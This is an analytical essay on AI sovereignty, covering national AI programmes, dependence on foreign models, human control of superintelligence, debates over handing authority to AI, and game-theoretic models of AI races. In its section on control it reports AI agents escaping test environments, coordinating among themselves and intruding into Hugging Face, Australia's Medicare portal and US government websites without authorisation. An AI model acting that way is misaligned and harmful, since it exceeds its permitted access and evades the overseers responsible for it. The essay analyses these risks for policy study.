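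South Korea has the strictest idea of what counts as sovereign. In 2025 its government chose five teams to build national models, promised them chips and data, and planned to eliminate the weakest in stages. The teams had to train their models from scratch. In January 2026 the science ministry eliminated Naver Cloud, part of the country's biggest internet company, because its model used a ready-made image-reading component from the Chinese company Alibaba. The ministry was funding the teams to develop capability, and wanted proof that Koreans could build a whole model themselves. It therefore rejected reuse that an engineer might call sensible, since the component was free to download and Alibaba could not have switched it off.

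India has a more modest aim and gets a fair amount for its money. Its programme rents processors to start-ups and universities for less than a dollar an hour, and Macron praised India in New Delhi for developing "sovereign" small language models, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron*. Small models suit a country with 22 constitutionally recognised languages and many cheap phones. But they do little to protect India if it also comes to rely on foreign frontier models.

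In Canada, the domestic developer Cohere used its government support to buy capacity in an Ontario data centre run by CoreWeave, an American company. Nvidia's processors do most of the computing in all four programmes, including in JUPITER, the German supercomputer that the EU presents as a foundation of its AI independence. None of the four has produced a model that rivals the leading American ones, but they have made it easier for local researchers to train models and given each country more people who understand how the technology works.

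### Macron's proposal for a shared model

At the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, the day Trump introduced "super intelligence" there, Macron called for AI infrastructure independent of both the United States and China. He urged states to invest in their own capacity and to pool resources for open-source frontier models, according to Zvezda's *Макрон призвал создать независимую от США и Китая инфраструктуру ИИ* (2026), a short item from Russia's military broadcaster. Zvezda is usually an unreliable source on French policy, but this proposal fits what Macron had said since June.

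Pooling spreads a cost that is too high for nearly any middle power to pay alone. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, had suggested something similar after the Anthropic order, a consortium in which the EU would share compute with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Openness reduces how much the partners have to trust each other. If France and Canada paid for a closed model that ran in Paris, Canada would have swapped one foreign supplier for another. With an open model, each could keep a copy and run it at home, whatever happened to the partnership.

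Openness also creates a problem, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. The partners would have to agree in advance on what to do if their model turned out to be as good at hacking as Mythos 5. They would also have to decide where to put the data centres and whose companies get the contracts, and European projects tend to stall on such questions.

A shared programme could also justify its cost by training people to audit models. A government that can run its own tests does not have to rely on a supplier's assurance that a model is safe or Washington's claim that it is dangerous. In June, foreign governments without this capacity could do little to judge whether the Amazon report justified the order. Testing needs expert staff, some compute and access to the model, but it costs far less than training a frontier model.

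France's AI plans rely heavily on foreign money, including up to €75 billion for data centres from the Japanese investment company SoftBank (Stanciuc, 2026, *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch*). A Japanese owner is less worrying than an American one if the fear is an order from Washington, and a data centre on French soil is subject to French law. Still, foreign investors would own much of France's AI infrastructure. Macron was still asking for more investment in December, Euronews reported in *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026).

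Some European experts want a large joint investment in European AI, while others think Europe has already lost the AI race and should secure its access through contracts and trade policy, according to The Decoder. Contracts would have been little use in June, since Anthropic had to obey the order whatever it had promised its customers. Trade policy might work better. Macron hinted at this in Évian when he warned that American AI firms could lose value if they switch off access, as Newsday (2026) reported. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor of technology and regulation, doubts that closing the gap is worth the cost if Europe's models are only a few percentage points behind. She would rather see smaller, more efficient models and alliances with like-minded countries.

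### Managed interdependence

Tanner and colleagues, in a study for the think tanks Brookings and CEPS, give the fullest version of the advice to live with dependence and organise it better. They recommend that governments map their dependencies, spread them over several partners, pick the few layers where spending would make a difference, and insist on portability, so that a customer can move its data and software to another supplier. They also warn that a national programme can protect favoured companies from competition, leave expensive data centres half empty, split the world into incompatible systems, or help an authoritarian government watch its citizens.

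In *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Belli (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a Brazilian perspective. He defines AI sovereignty as a country's capacity to "understand, develop, and regulate" AI systems, and considers self-sufficiency impossible for most countries. He lists education, cyber security and AI safety among a state's needs, alongside chips and data. Under this definition, a country with good regulators and engineers could be more sovereign than one with a bigger data centre but no one who understands the systems running in it.

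A Spanish hospital group that uses AI to summarise patients' notes could follow this advice by using software that works with several models, signing a contract that lets it take its data elsewhere, and testing a second model in advance. If the first model suddenly became unavailable, the group could switch to the second by the next day, and doctors would notice only a slight change in the style of the summaries. These precautions cost little, and most organisations should probably take them whatever they think about sovereignty.

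But a second model protects the hospital less if it comes from the same country as the first. If the hospital's suppliers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, a US government order covering all American frontier models would remove all three. To guard against that, the hospital needs a Chinese or European model, or an open-weight one already stored on its own computers. All of these lag behind the best American models, which hardly matters for patients' notes but could matter a great deal for cyber defence. Managed interdependence therefore works well for ordinary uses and less well at the frontier, where there are few suppliers.

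It also works better for countries that others depend on in return. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make most of the specialised memory that AI processors need. The US government therefore has to be careful about upsetting either country. A state with nothing comparable can diversify its suppliers but has little to threaten them with, so it depends on them much more than they depend on it.

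### The comparison with oil

Yew and colleagues draw on the fight for sovereign oil to warn that sovereignty can become a product sold by the same firms it was supposed to limit.

Iran's experience in the 1950s fits the warning well. In 1951 its government nationalised the oil industry, taking it from the British company that later became BP. The company organised a boycott that left Iran hardly able to sell its oil. After the United States and Britain helped to overthrow the prime minister in 1953, Iran signed an agreement with a consortium of Western companies. Iran officially owned the oil, but the consortium pumped and sold it. The consortium paid Iran half of the profits but would not let Iranian auditors see its books, so Iran could not check that it was receiving its full share.

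A ministry that buys a "sovereign" cloud from a foreign company may be in a similar position. The servers are in its capital and the system is called national in the contract, but the company writes the software, decides when to update it and knows far more about how it works than the ministry does. The American export offer promises that buyers will own what American firms build, but it raises the same doubt. Buyers can reduce that doubt by demanding the right to inspect the system and the right to leave, neither of which Iran got.

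The history of oil is also more encouraging than the Iranian case suggests. Producing countries trained their own engineers, founded the OPEC cartel in 1960, and took over most of the industry during the 1970s. Saudi Arabia had bought out the American owners of Aramco by 1980. These countries gained real control some decades after formal ownership, once they had the skills to use it and had learned to act together. A government might reasonably buy a foreign AI system now and plan to gain real control of it later in the same way.

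But Saudi Arabia had the oil, which the companies could not move to Texas and the Saudis could refuse to sell. Countries that import AI are more like countries that import oil. After Arab producers cut off the United States and the Netherlands in 1973, oil importers founded the International Energy Agency in 1974. Its members now have to hold emergency stocks worth at least 90 days of net oil imports and help one another in a crisis. A shared reserve of compute, with good open-weight models already installed, would serve a similar purpose. Its managers would have to keep replacing the models, though, because a frontier model is somewhat dated within six months, while stored oil keeps for years.

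## Does sovereignty require humans to stay in control of AI?

A country that builds data centres or stockpiles models assumes that the models will do what its officials tell them. That is mostly true of AI today. Some campaigners and AI executives think it would not be true of a superintelligence, and that a state could lose its sovereignty at the very moment it seemed to have won the race to build one. The argument goes roughly like this:

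1. Sovereignty is the power to make the final decisions about what happens in a territory.
2. A superintelligence that nobody could stop or correct would take that power from everyone, including the state that built it.
3. A state that built a superintelligence in the near future would probably be unable to stop or correct it.
4. So a state that won the race would probably lose its sovereignty.

The first premise is about control, in Krasner's sense, rather than legal authority. Somalia kept its seat at the United Nations after its government collapsed in 1991, though for years nobody in Mogadishu could enforce a law across the country. A state that had lost control to AI might likewise keep its seat and its right to sign treaties. Anyone who uses "sovereignty" in the purely legal sense can therefore reject the conclusion. But few of the governments now spending billions on AI sovereignty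 would be content with legal sovereignty alone.

The second premise is easier to accept if the AI wants to run the country than if it doesn't. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales distinguishes AI systems gaining a lot of power from humans losing theirs, which people tend to treat as the same event. He mostly assumes that AI systems will gain power, though he notes that many people, including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, doubt even this, and he asks whether humans would then lose it. They might not, since an uncontrollable system that cared only about proving theorems could leave a parliament alone. But the parliament would then make decisions only until one of them got in the system's way, perhaps by rationing its electricity. Hungary's government was in a similar position in 1956, when Soviet troops overthrew it within days of its announcement that it was leaving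 the Warsaw Pact.

### Who makes the argument

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, comes closest to the version above. In his paper *Control Inversion*, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, he writes that tools "bestow" power on their users but expects highly autonomous AI to "absorb" it. He concludes that a race to superintelligence is "ultimately self-defeating". In *Statement* (2026), he asked every country to halt the most dangerous work, in particular recursive self-improvement, but said that people could still build controllable tools to cure diseases.

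Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI wants governments to ban superintelligence outright, and in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged them not to wait for "another warning shot". His group mainly warns about human extinction, and its *Superintelligent AI* compares the risk of extinction from AI to that from nuclear war. But countries could lose their sovereignty to AI without human extinction, for example if a superintelligence kept everyone healthy but ignored their elections.

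Will Marshall, a former NASA scientist who co-founded the satellite company Planet Labs, prefers the phrase "human sovereignty". He warned in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty* (2026) that key decisions across global society could soon pass from humans to machines. His phrase refers to the whole species rather than to individual states. If Americans kept perfect control of a superintelligence and used it to govern Peru, Peru would lose its sovereignty even though humans would still be sovereign.

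### OpenAI's post of 30 November 2026

OpenAI is trying to build superintelligence, and it now accepts a good deal of this argument. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed two principles for every leading AI developer:

1. There should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people's own abilities grow.
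2. Before going past each new threshold of capability, a developer should have to show that it has sufficient safeguards.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future. They also argued that alignment, which means giving an AI system the goals people want it to have, may not be enough. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, they wrote that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond our understanding. This goes further than the usual worry about machines with bad goals, because an official who cannot follow what a system is doing cannot check that its goals are still good.

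OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so a lower score is better. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that the score is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from letting a model reason at length. It also suits the first principle badly, because that principle sets limits relative to people, and language models overtook people at predicting the next word years before they could do most office work. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend instead on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

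Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. Faisal notes that they did not give governments a role either, although, according to Outlook Business, Pachocki had said in September that laboratories could not deal with the risks alone. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called their post a fancy way of "saying there are no limits".

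OpenAI stopped work on its strongest models for a time in September after an agent escaped from a training environment. Constantin quotes the company's claim that this came "at a real competitive cost". But a company that sets its own limit and judges its own safeguards can always decide that conditions have improved. Altman and Brockman called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and wrote that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems. They want countries to keep competing under a limit on how fast AI advances, but nobody has agreed to enforce one.

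### The dispute over ceding decisions to AI

OpenAI published its post during a debate about whether people should want to stay in charge at all. In October Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience that the AI industry had reached a "silent consensus" that machines would increasingly control companies and governing bodies. He said people in the industry agree that this is inevitable, but not that it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) described an employee of a big AI laboratory who held this view. He told her that he did not prefer rule by a benevolent AI, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence arrived and that it was better than everyone dying.

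On 25 November, Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with the company's internal discussions. She also cited past remarks by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who argued in February that people would want AI to take over decisions in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In a 2024 essay, he imagined one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think worth rewarding in people. Wang of Meta wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman made a similar point.

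An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will, and said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He opposes letting AI govern, but thinks that letting it do particular jobs, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, will often save lives. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with Amodei (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender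 human free will'*).

*Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) pointed out that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. Most of them fit his distinction well enough, since a country that lets AI drive its buses can still change the law on buses. The passage about handing out resources fits less well, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. But he offered it as one possibility, and he has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they decide worse than a machine would.

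Observers disagree about how far to believe Amodei. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and says that other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the original report uncharitable and Amodei's position consistent over the years. He is more worried that no AI company has a workable plan for keeping people in charge of a superintelligence, whatever its leaders prefer. Apart from not building one, he knows of no alternative to a handover that isn't at least as bad. If he is right, Amodei's private opinion doesn't matter much, because a company that sincerely opposes a handover could still cause one.

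### How uncertain is control?

Several incidents in 2026 showed that developers do not fully control even today's systems. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills got out of their test environment and into the live systems of Hugging Face, the largest platform for open AI models. *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI* (Fortunato, 2026) reports that around 1,200 agents had found a way to message one another through shared infrastructure. Fortunato argues that no single model explains what they did as a group, and that European law could miss such behaviour because it assesses models one at a time.

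*The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) lists other cases that came to light in September. In June, an OpenAI agent had broken into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. OpenAI learned of this in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September. OpenAI agents had also accessed websites of the American financial regulator and the Department of Commerce. OpenAI had not noticed these intrusions, which were found by researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory.

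The agents clearly acted against OpenAI's intentions. It is less clear whether OpenAI could stop them. It could shut them down once it knew what they were doing, but it could do nothing about intrusions it had missed. In October, a hacker used AI agents to breach more than a hundred company websites. Those agents did what their user wanted, so that attack was not a loss of control.

Developers' own safety tests offer limited reassurance. Over the summer OpenAI announced that one of its models might have "critical" hacking abilities, the highest danger rating in the company's safety framework. Soon afterwards, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dismantled the team responsible for such ratings, as ControlAI's Bilge (2026) pointed out in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*. The rating covers what a model can do, not whether it obeys, but a disobedient model is harder to contain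 if it hacks well.

An optimist can point out that people are finding these faults while the stakes are still modest, and that better training may make them rare. But even if an agent broke its instructions in only 1% of tasks, a company that gave it a million tasks would have about 10,000 violations to catch. It is also unclear how well good behaviour in today's models predicts the behaviour of a system that understands its tests better than the testers do. The computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks people can stay in control by using AI to monitor other AI, but according to Mowshowitz, even he expects them to fail on the present path.

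So the third premise, that a state would probably be unable to control a superintelligence, remains a judgement, and reasonable people disagree widely about the odds. But a government can take the argument seriously without thinking that loss of control is likely. Most governments would reject a power station that had a one in ten chance of permanently ending their ability to govern.

### A rival's controlled superintelligence

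If control turns out to be easy, the first state to build a superintelligence would command it. Other states might then lose their sovereignty to that state, including any that had held back to protect their own. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Mowshowitz mentions advanced drone swarms and decisive cyber weapons as possible results, and thinks that sufficiently strong AI could upend nuclear deterrence. According to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, Altman told OpenAI's staff that in one possible endgame a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs" (their AI chips).

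This is true, but it does not justify racing. A government with an even chance of winning and a 30% chance of controlling what it builds would keep its sovereignty in 15% of cases (0.5 × 0.3). Those odds are terrible, but they are still better than standing aside if a rival is then certain to win and take everything. The argument from human control therefore gives a state a strong reason to want everyone to stop, but a much weaker reason to stop alone, unless it can find some other protection against the winner.

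### Can a people choose to hand decisions over?

A sovereign people can delegate power. Parliaments let central banks set interest rates, and members of the European Union let a common court overrule their governments. If voters chose to let a superintelligence run the health service, or even the economy, because they thought it would do better than ministers, it would seem odd to stop them in the name of sovereignty.

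The French jurist Jean Bodin, who gave sovereignty its classic definition in 1576, argued that the people remain sovereign if they can take back the power they grant, because whoever holds it is only their trustee, but that someone who receives it for good becomes the sovereign. Central banks pass this test because a parliament can change their mandate by an ordinary law. The European Union also passes because its members can leave, as Britain did in 2020 after a referendum. By Bodin's test, voters who handed power to a superintelligence beyond human control would end their own sovereignty, since neither they nor later generations could take the power back.

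In practice, a state may never face such a clear choice. Fortunato argues that each decision to pass a task to an AI agent can be rational, even though together these decisions separate formal authority from effective control. A tax office might let AI select which returns to audit, then let it settle simple disputes, then retire the inspectors who could have done either task. The minister could still legally switch the system off, but after ten years nobody at the office would know how to collect taxes without it. Amodei's distinction between governing and doing jobs helps little here, because every step in this example is a job. A state that wanted to be able to take tasks back would have to pay for that ability, for example by training inspectors it did not strictly need.

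There is also no sign that any country's people have chosen to hand control to AI. Williams calls the idea extremely unpopular with the general public, though he thinks it is mainstream in parts of the AI world. And one nation's consent would not cover its neighbours. Americans could vote to put a superintelligence in charge of the United States, but if nobody could control it, Canadians would have to live with the result too.

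### Which humans?

Nearly everyone now endorses human control, from the leaders behind September's "Call for Control" to China's government. In the Norwegian opinion piece *Kontrollen over KI handler om statssikkerhet* ("Control of AI is about state security"), Kabashi (2026) observes that the great powers recognise many of the same risks but mean very different things by "human control". The term could refer to control by a parliament, a ruling party, a general or a chief executive. Bales makes the related point that a cruel dictator losing control of a society differs from a democracy losing it, and the dictator's subjects might even welcome the change.

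At present, the humans who control AI mostly work for AI companies. According to a New York Times report that Görgen cites, OpenAI employees warned managers months before the Hugging Face incident that nobody was adequately monitoring new models during tests, and were told that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. In late September about 20 executives and investors met Trump at the White House and signed a "morally binding" pledge to police themselves. Under the pledge, outside auditors would report to an independent committee, which Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said would be each company's own board. No public authority would see the reports. OpenAI and its competitors already hold a good deal of power, although OpenAI says it does not want power "concentrated among a few companies, governments, or individuals".

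Human control of AI is necessary for sovereignty but not sufficient. The objection is right that it leaves open the most political question, which is who holds that control. But that question arises only while some human can still stop the AI. Citizens can vote out a government that misuses AI, courts can fine a company, and a dictator eventually dies. None of these remedies works on a system that nobody can correct.

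Sovereignty requires that the people able to stop an AI system answer to the state's own laws, which is a more specific condition than human control. When Fable 5 was withdrawn in June, humans were firmly in control throughout, and the United States was exercising its sovereignty, but no one who answered to the British Parliament had any say in the withdrawal.

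## Do rival states share an interest in restraint?

A state that races to build a superintelligence may lose control of it, but a state that holds back may end up at the mercy of a rival that raced and won. Even if the American and Chinese governments both wanted nobody to build one yet, they could still race, because each has to guess what the other will do. Game theory, the mathematical study of such decisions, has two standard models that might fit their position, and an agreement is much easier to reach in one than in the other.

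### The two dilemmas

In the prisoner's dilemma, the police hold two suspects in separate cells and offer each a shorter sentence for informing on the other. Each does better by informing, whatever the other does, so both inform and spend longer in prison than if both had kept quiet. If the AI race has the same structure, a government gains by racing when its rival holds back, because it wins, and also when its rival races, because it avoids certain defeat. Each government would then break a promise of restraint even if it were sure the other would keep its own.

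The trust dilemma, or stag hunt, comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a deer if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. A share of the deer is worth more than a hare, so each hunter should stay if he expects the others to stay, and go after a hare if he expects them to leave. Everyone staying and everyone hunting hares are both Nash equilibria, meaning that no hunter can do better by changing only his own choice. In a race of this kind, neither government wants to cheat a partner that is keeping its word, but it is difficult to convince each that the other will keep it.

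### The 2013 race model

Much later work on AI races builds on a short paper from Oxford, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), which models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner at 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival.

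If teams don't know their own or each other's capabilities, each settles on a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), or 1 if that is lower, where *n* is the number of teams, *e* is the enmity between them, and *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. With two teams, full enmity and *μ* = 1, the safety level is 0.5 and half of all races end in disaster, rising to 80% with five teams. If the two teams halve their enmity, the risk disappears, because a rival's victory is no longer bad enough for either team to risk disaster to prevent it.

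In the model, disaster is more likely when all the teams can see one another's capabilities, because the leader is then only as careful as its lead allows. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of disaster. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk for two teams rises from one half to two thirds. This is awkward for governments, which need some openness to trust each other. But the harm in the model comes from knowing how far a rival has got, whereas an agreement mainly requires evidence that the rival has stopped.

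Armstrong and colleagues modelled development teams rather than states, and the teams can choose how recklessly to race but cannot opt out.

### The Manhattan Trap

States do have that choice, and Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that they should use it. The title refers to a 2024 proposal by a commission of the US Congress for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AI with general abilities before China does. Katzke and Futerman criticise the case for such a race on its own terms. They say that it needs two assumptions:

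1. The first state to build a superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, which means that it could defeat even a nuclear power without fearing retaliation.
2. Governments are rational, put their own survival first, and understand what a superintelligence could do.

They don't defend either assumption. They argue that anyone who accepts both should expect a race to be disastrous.

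The first danger is war. If an American superintelligence could disable China's nuclear deterrent, China would have reason to attack American data centres before the project finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional missiles to try to keep the war small. It might steal the model instead. Better security would make theft harder but an attack more tempting. The United States could avoid this danger if China did not realise what was at stake, but that contradicts the second assumption. It could try to keep the project secret, but enormous data centres are hard to hide. China might also choose not to attack because it expected to win the race, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

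Assuming a decisive advantage also makes loss of control look worse. A system that can defeat every army on Earth threatens its own makers if they cannot control it. To get that far ahead of every rival, it would probably have to improve very fast, perhaps by doing its own AI research, which would leave people little time to adapt their safety methods. Katzke and Futerman claim only that people who expect a decisive advantage should think loss of control more likely than they otherwise would, and take no position on how likely it is.

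Even a state that avoided war and kept control of its AI might not like the result. The few people in charge of an American system that could overpower China could also use it to overpower Congress and the courts, so winning the race might end the democracy the country was trying to defend.

This last argument may not sway decision-makers, since a president or party leader who expects to be among those few might find concentrated power attractive. The argument about war is stronger, but it assumes that a state would dare to attack a nuclear power. A believable threat of sabotage might also stop a race without any agreement. The argument about control seems the most useful for diplomacy, because no government gains from a system that nobody controls.

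Katzke and Futerman conclude that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both show restraint and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. (Their table lists each pair of values in the reverse of the usual order, so reading it the usual way gives a different game.) With these values, restraint is the better choice for a state if the chance that its rival will also show restraint is greater than one in nine. They argue that checks on compliance could therefore support an agreement even if they were far from perfect. That follows if a race is as bad as they assume, but a government that thinks it less bad will want much more reassurance that its rival will comply.

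They also describe a case in which a state would build a superintelligence despite the danger. Suppose the United States is about to build one and thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control. If it stops, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control itself, whether or not China keeps control. A government that cares only about its own survival will go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. But if an agreement cut the chance of China building one to 5%, the same government would stop.

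### A worked example

An example with invented numbers can show where the line between the two dilemmas falls. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 6 to each side, winning the race 10, and losing it 1. Loss of control is worth 0 to both, whoever causes it. If both race, each is equally likely to win. Let *p* be the probability that a race ends in loss of control, and assume for now that it is the same with one racer or two. The expected payoff is then 10(1 − *p*) for a state that races alone, 5.5(1 − *p*) for each state if both race, and 1 − *p* for a state that holds back while the other races.

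| First state | Second state | Value to the first state if *p* = 0.2 | Value to the first state if *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrains | Restrains | 6 | 6 |
| Races | Restrains | 8 | 5 |
| Restrains | Races | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Races | Races | 4.4 | 2.75 |

At a risk of 0.2, racing is better whatever the rival does. It yields 8 instead of 6 if the rival restrains, and 4.4 instead of 0.8 if the rival races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and both states end up with 4.4 when they could have had 6. At a risk of 0.5, racing alone yields 5, less than the 6 from mutual restraint, so a state that trusts its rival to restrain will do the same. If the rival races, racing is still better, yielding 2.75 instead of 0.5, so this is a trust dilemma. The change from one game to the other comes at a risk of 0.4, where racing alone yields 6, the same as mutual restraint.

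Even at a risk of 0.5, a state needs to be fairly confident that its rival will show restraint. If it puts that probability at *q*, restraint is worth 6*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*) and racing is worth 5*q* + 2.75(1 − *q*), so restraint is better only if *q* is above about 0.69. A government that gave its rival a 60% chance of keeping its word would therefore race, even though it wanted the agreement and the rival might have wanted it too. At a risk of 0.8, it would need to be only about 18% confident.

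The two governments must also hold fairly similar beliefs about the risk. If Washington puts it at 0.2 and Beijing at 0.5, Washington will race whatever Beijing does. Beijing will expect this and race too, though it would have held back if Washington were as worried. The less worried government in effect decides for both, so evidence that changes its mind could matter as much as inspections.

States in a prisoner's dilemma can still reach an agreement, but it has to deter cheating as well as reassure them. At a risk of 0.2, a state that cheats can expect 8 if it goes unnoticed, but only 4.4 if its rival finds out early enough to join the race on equal terms. Cheating is therefore worse than keeping the agreement if the chance of early discovery is above about 56%.

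The example's result depends on the assumption that a lone racer runs the same risk as two. In the 2013 model, the danger comes from haste, and a team with no competitors would have no reason to skimp on safety. Suppose the risk is 0.5 with two racers but 0.3 with one. Racing alone is then worth 7, more than the 6 from mutual restraint, so each state is again tempted to cheat. The case for a trust dilemma is therefore strongest if superintelligence is hard to control even for a developer that takes its time. But a state that cheated in secret would probably hurry for fear of discovery, so its risk might not be much lower than in an open race.

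The other is the value of 0 for loss of control, which makes it only slightly worse than losing to a rival. A government might reasonably think human extinction is far worse than foreign domination and value it at −100. The game would then change at a risk of just under 4% instead of 40%.

### What leaders and experts believe about the risk

Typical expert estimates fall between those two figures. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and more than a third gave at least 10%. Whether a 5% risk creates a trust dilemma depends on how much worse than defeat a government thinks extinction would be. The survey is three years old and did not cover a race between states, which might well be more dangerous than ordinary development.

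*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites this survey and a 2023 statement in which leading AI figures from the United States and China compared the risk of extinction from AI to that from nuclear war. Finke assumes that governments willing to negotiate would take AI about as seriously as governments took nuclear war in the 1960s. President Kennedy reportedly thought the Cuban missile crisis had at least a one in three chance of ending in nuclear war. Finke says fears like this persuaded states to accept international nuclear inspections, which they might otherwise have resisted as costly or as an infringement of their sovereignty. The comparison is helpful, but scientists' signatures are weak evidence of what presidents think, and no president has yet experienced an AI scare as serious as the Cuban missile crisis.

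Some company leaders take the risk seriously and still favour competition. In an essay summarised by Semafor, Amodei called it plausible that AI could seize power, but he also wanted democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he complained that political institutions were far too slow for a technology that already wrote most of the code at major AI companies. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted mandatory tests for several dangers, including loss of control. By September he was asking companies to slow down. These views suit Amodei's interests, since his company is in the race, but they are also compatible in a trust dilemma, where it makes sense to race against a rival one distrusts while asking for rules that would make racing unnecessary.

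Heads of government matter more, but the evidence about them is thinner. Trump's description of the existential threat as a "hoax" implies, if he meant it, that he puts the risk close to zero. In the worked example, the United States would then race whatever China did. China's government insists on human control but has never said how likely it thinks loss of control is. Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that both countries were racing to build stronger models while voicing concern. That behaviour fits either dilemma, since two distrustful states race in both. Public statements are also a poor guide to what leaders believe, because leaders have reason to exaggerate the danger if they want rivals to slow down and to play it down if they want to avoid limits on themselves.

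### How far ahead is the United States?

The example gave the two sides equal chances, but American models are ahead. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives the newest estimate, reporting on 27 November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. The gap has averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI.

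The American government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gets similar results. In the spring, CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable as an OpenAI model from six months earlier. A Mozilla report puts Chinese open-weight models only four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware (*China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*).

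The gap looks much smaller in test scores. In April, Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of 2.7% from Stanford University's annual AI Index, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put it at around 3% in October. A small gap in scores is compatible with a lag of several months, because the best models all get nearly full marks on the easier tests. On one mathematics test by CAISI, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On an unpublished programming test, in which models rewrite software tools in a different language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

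Developers' own comparisons also need care. When Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3 in July, it claimed the model was comparable to the best American ones, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, found it significantly weaker than the newest frontier models at hacking tasks. Six to nine months seems a fair estimate of the Chinese lag in released models, though nobody outside the laboratories can compare unreleased ones.

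### Why the leader may refuse

A lead makes restraint less attractive to the state that has it. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of winning and the other values stay the same. At a risk of 0.5, the United States expects 4.1 from a race between the two and China expects 1.4. Both would still prefer mutual restraint, but the United States would have to be about 78% sure that China would hold back too, while China would have to be only about 47% sure of the United States. At a risk of 0.2, the United States expects 6.56 from the race, which is more than the 6 it gets from mutual restraint, so it would reject even an agreement that nobody could break.

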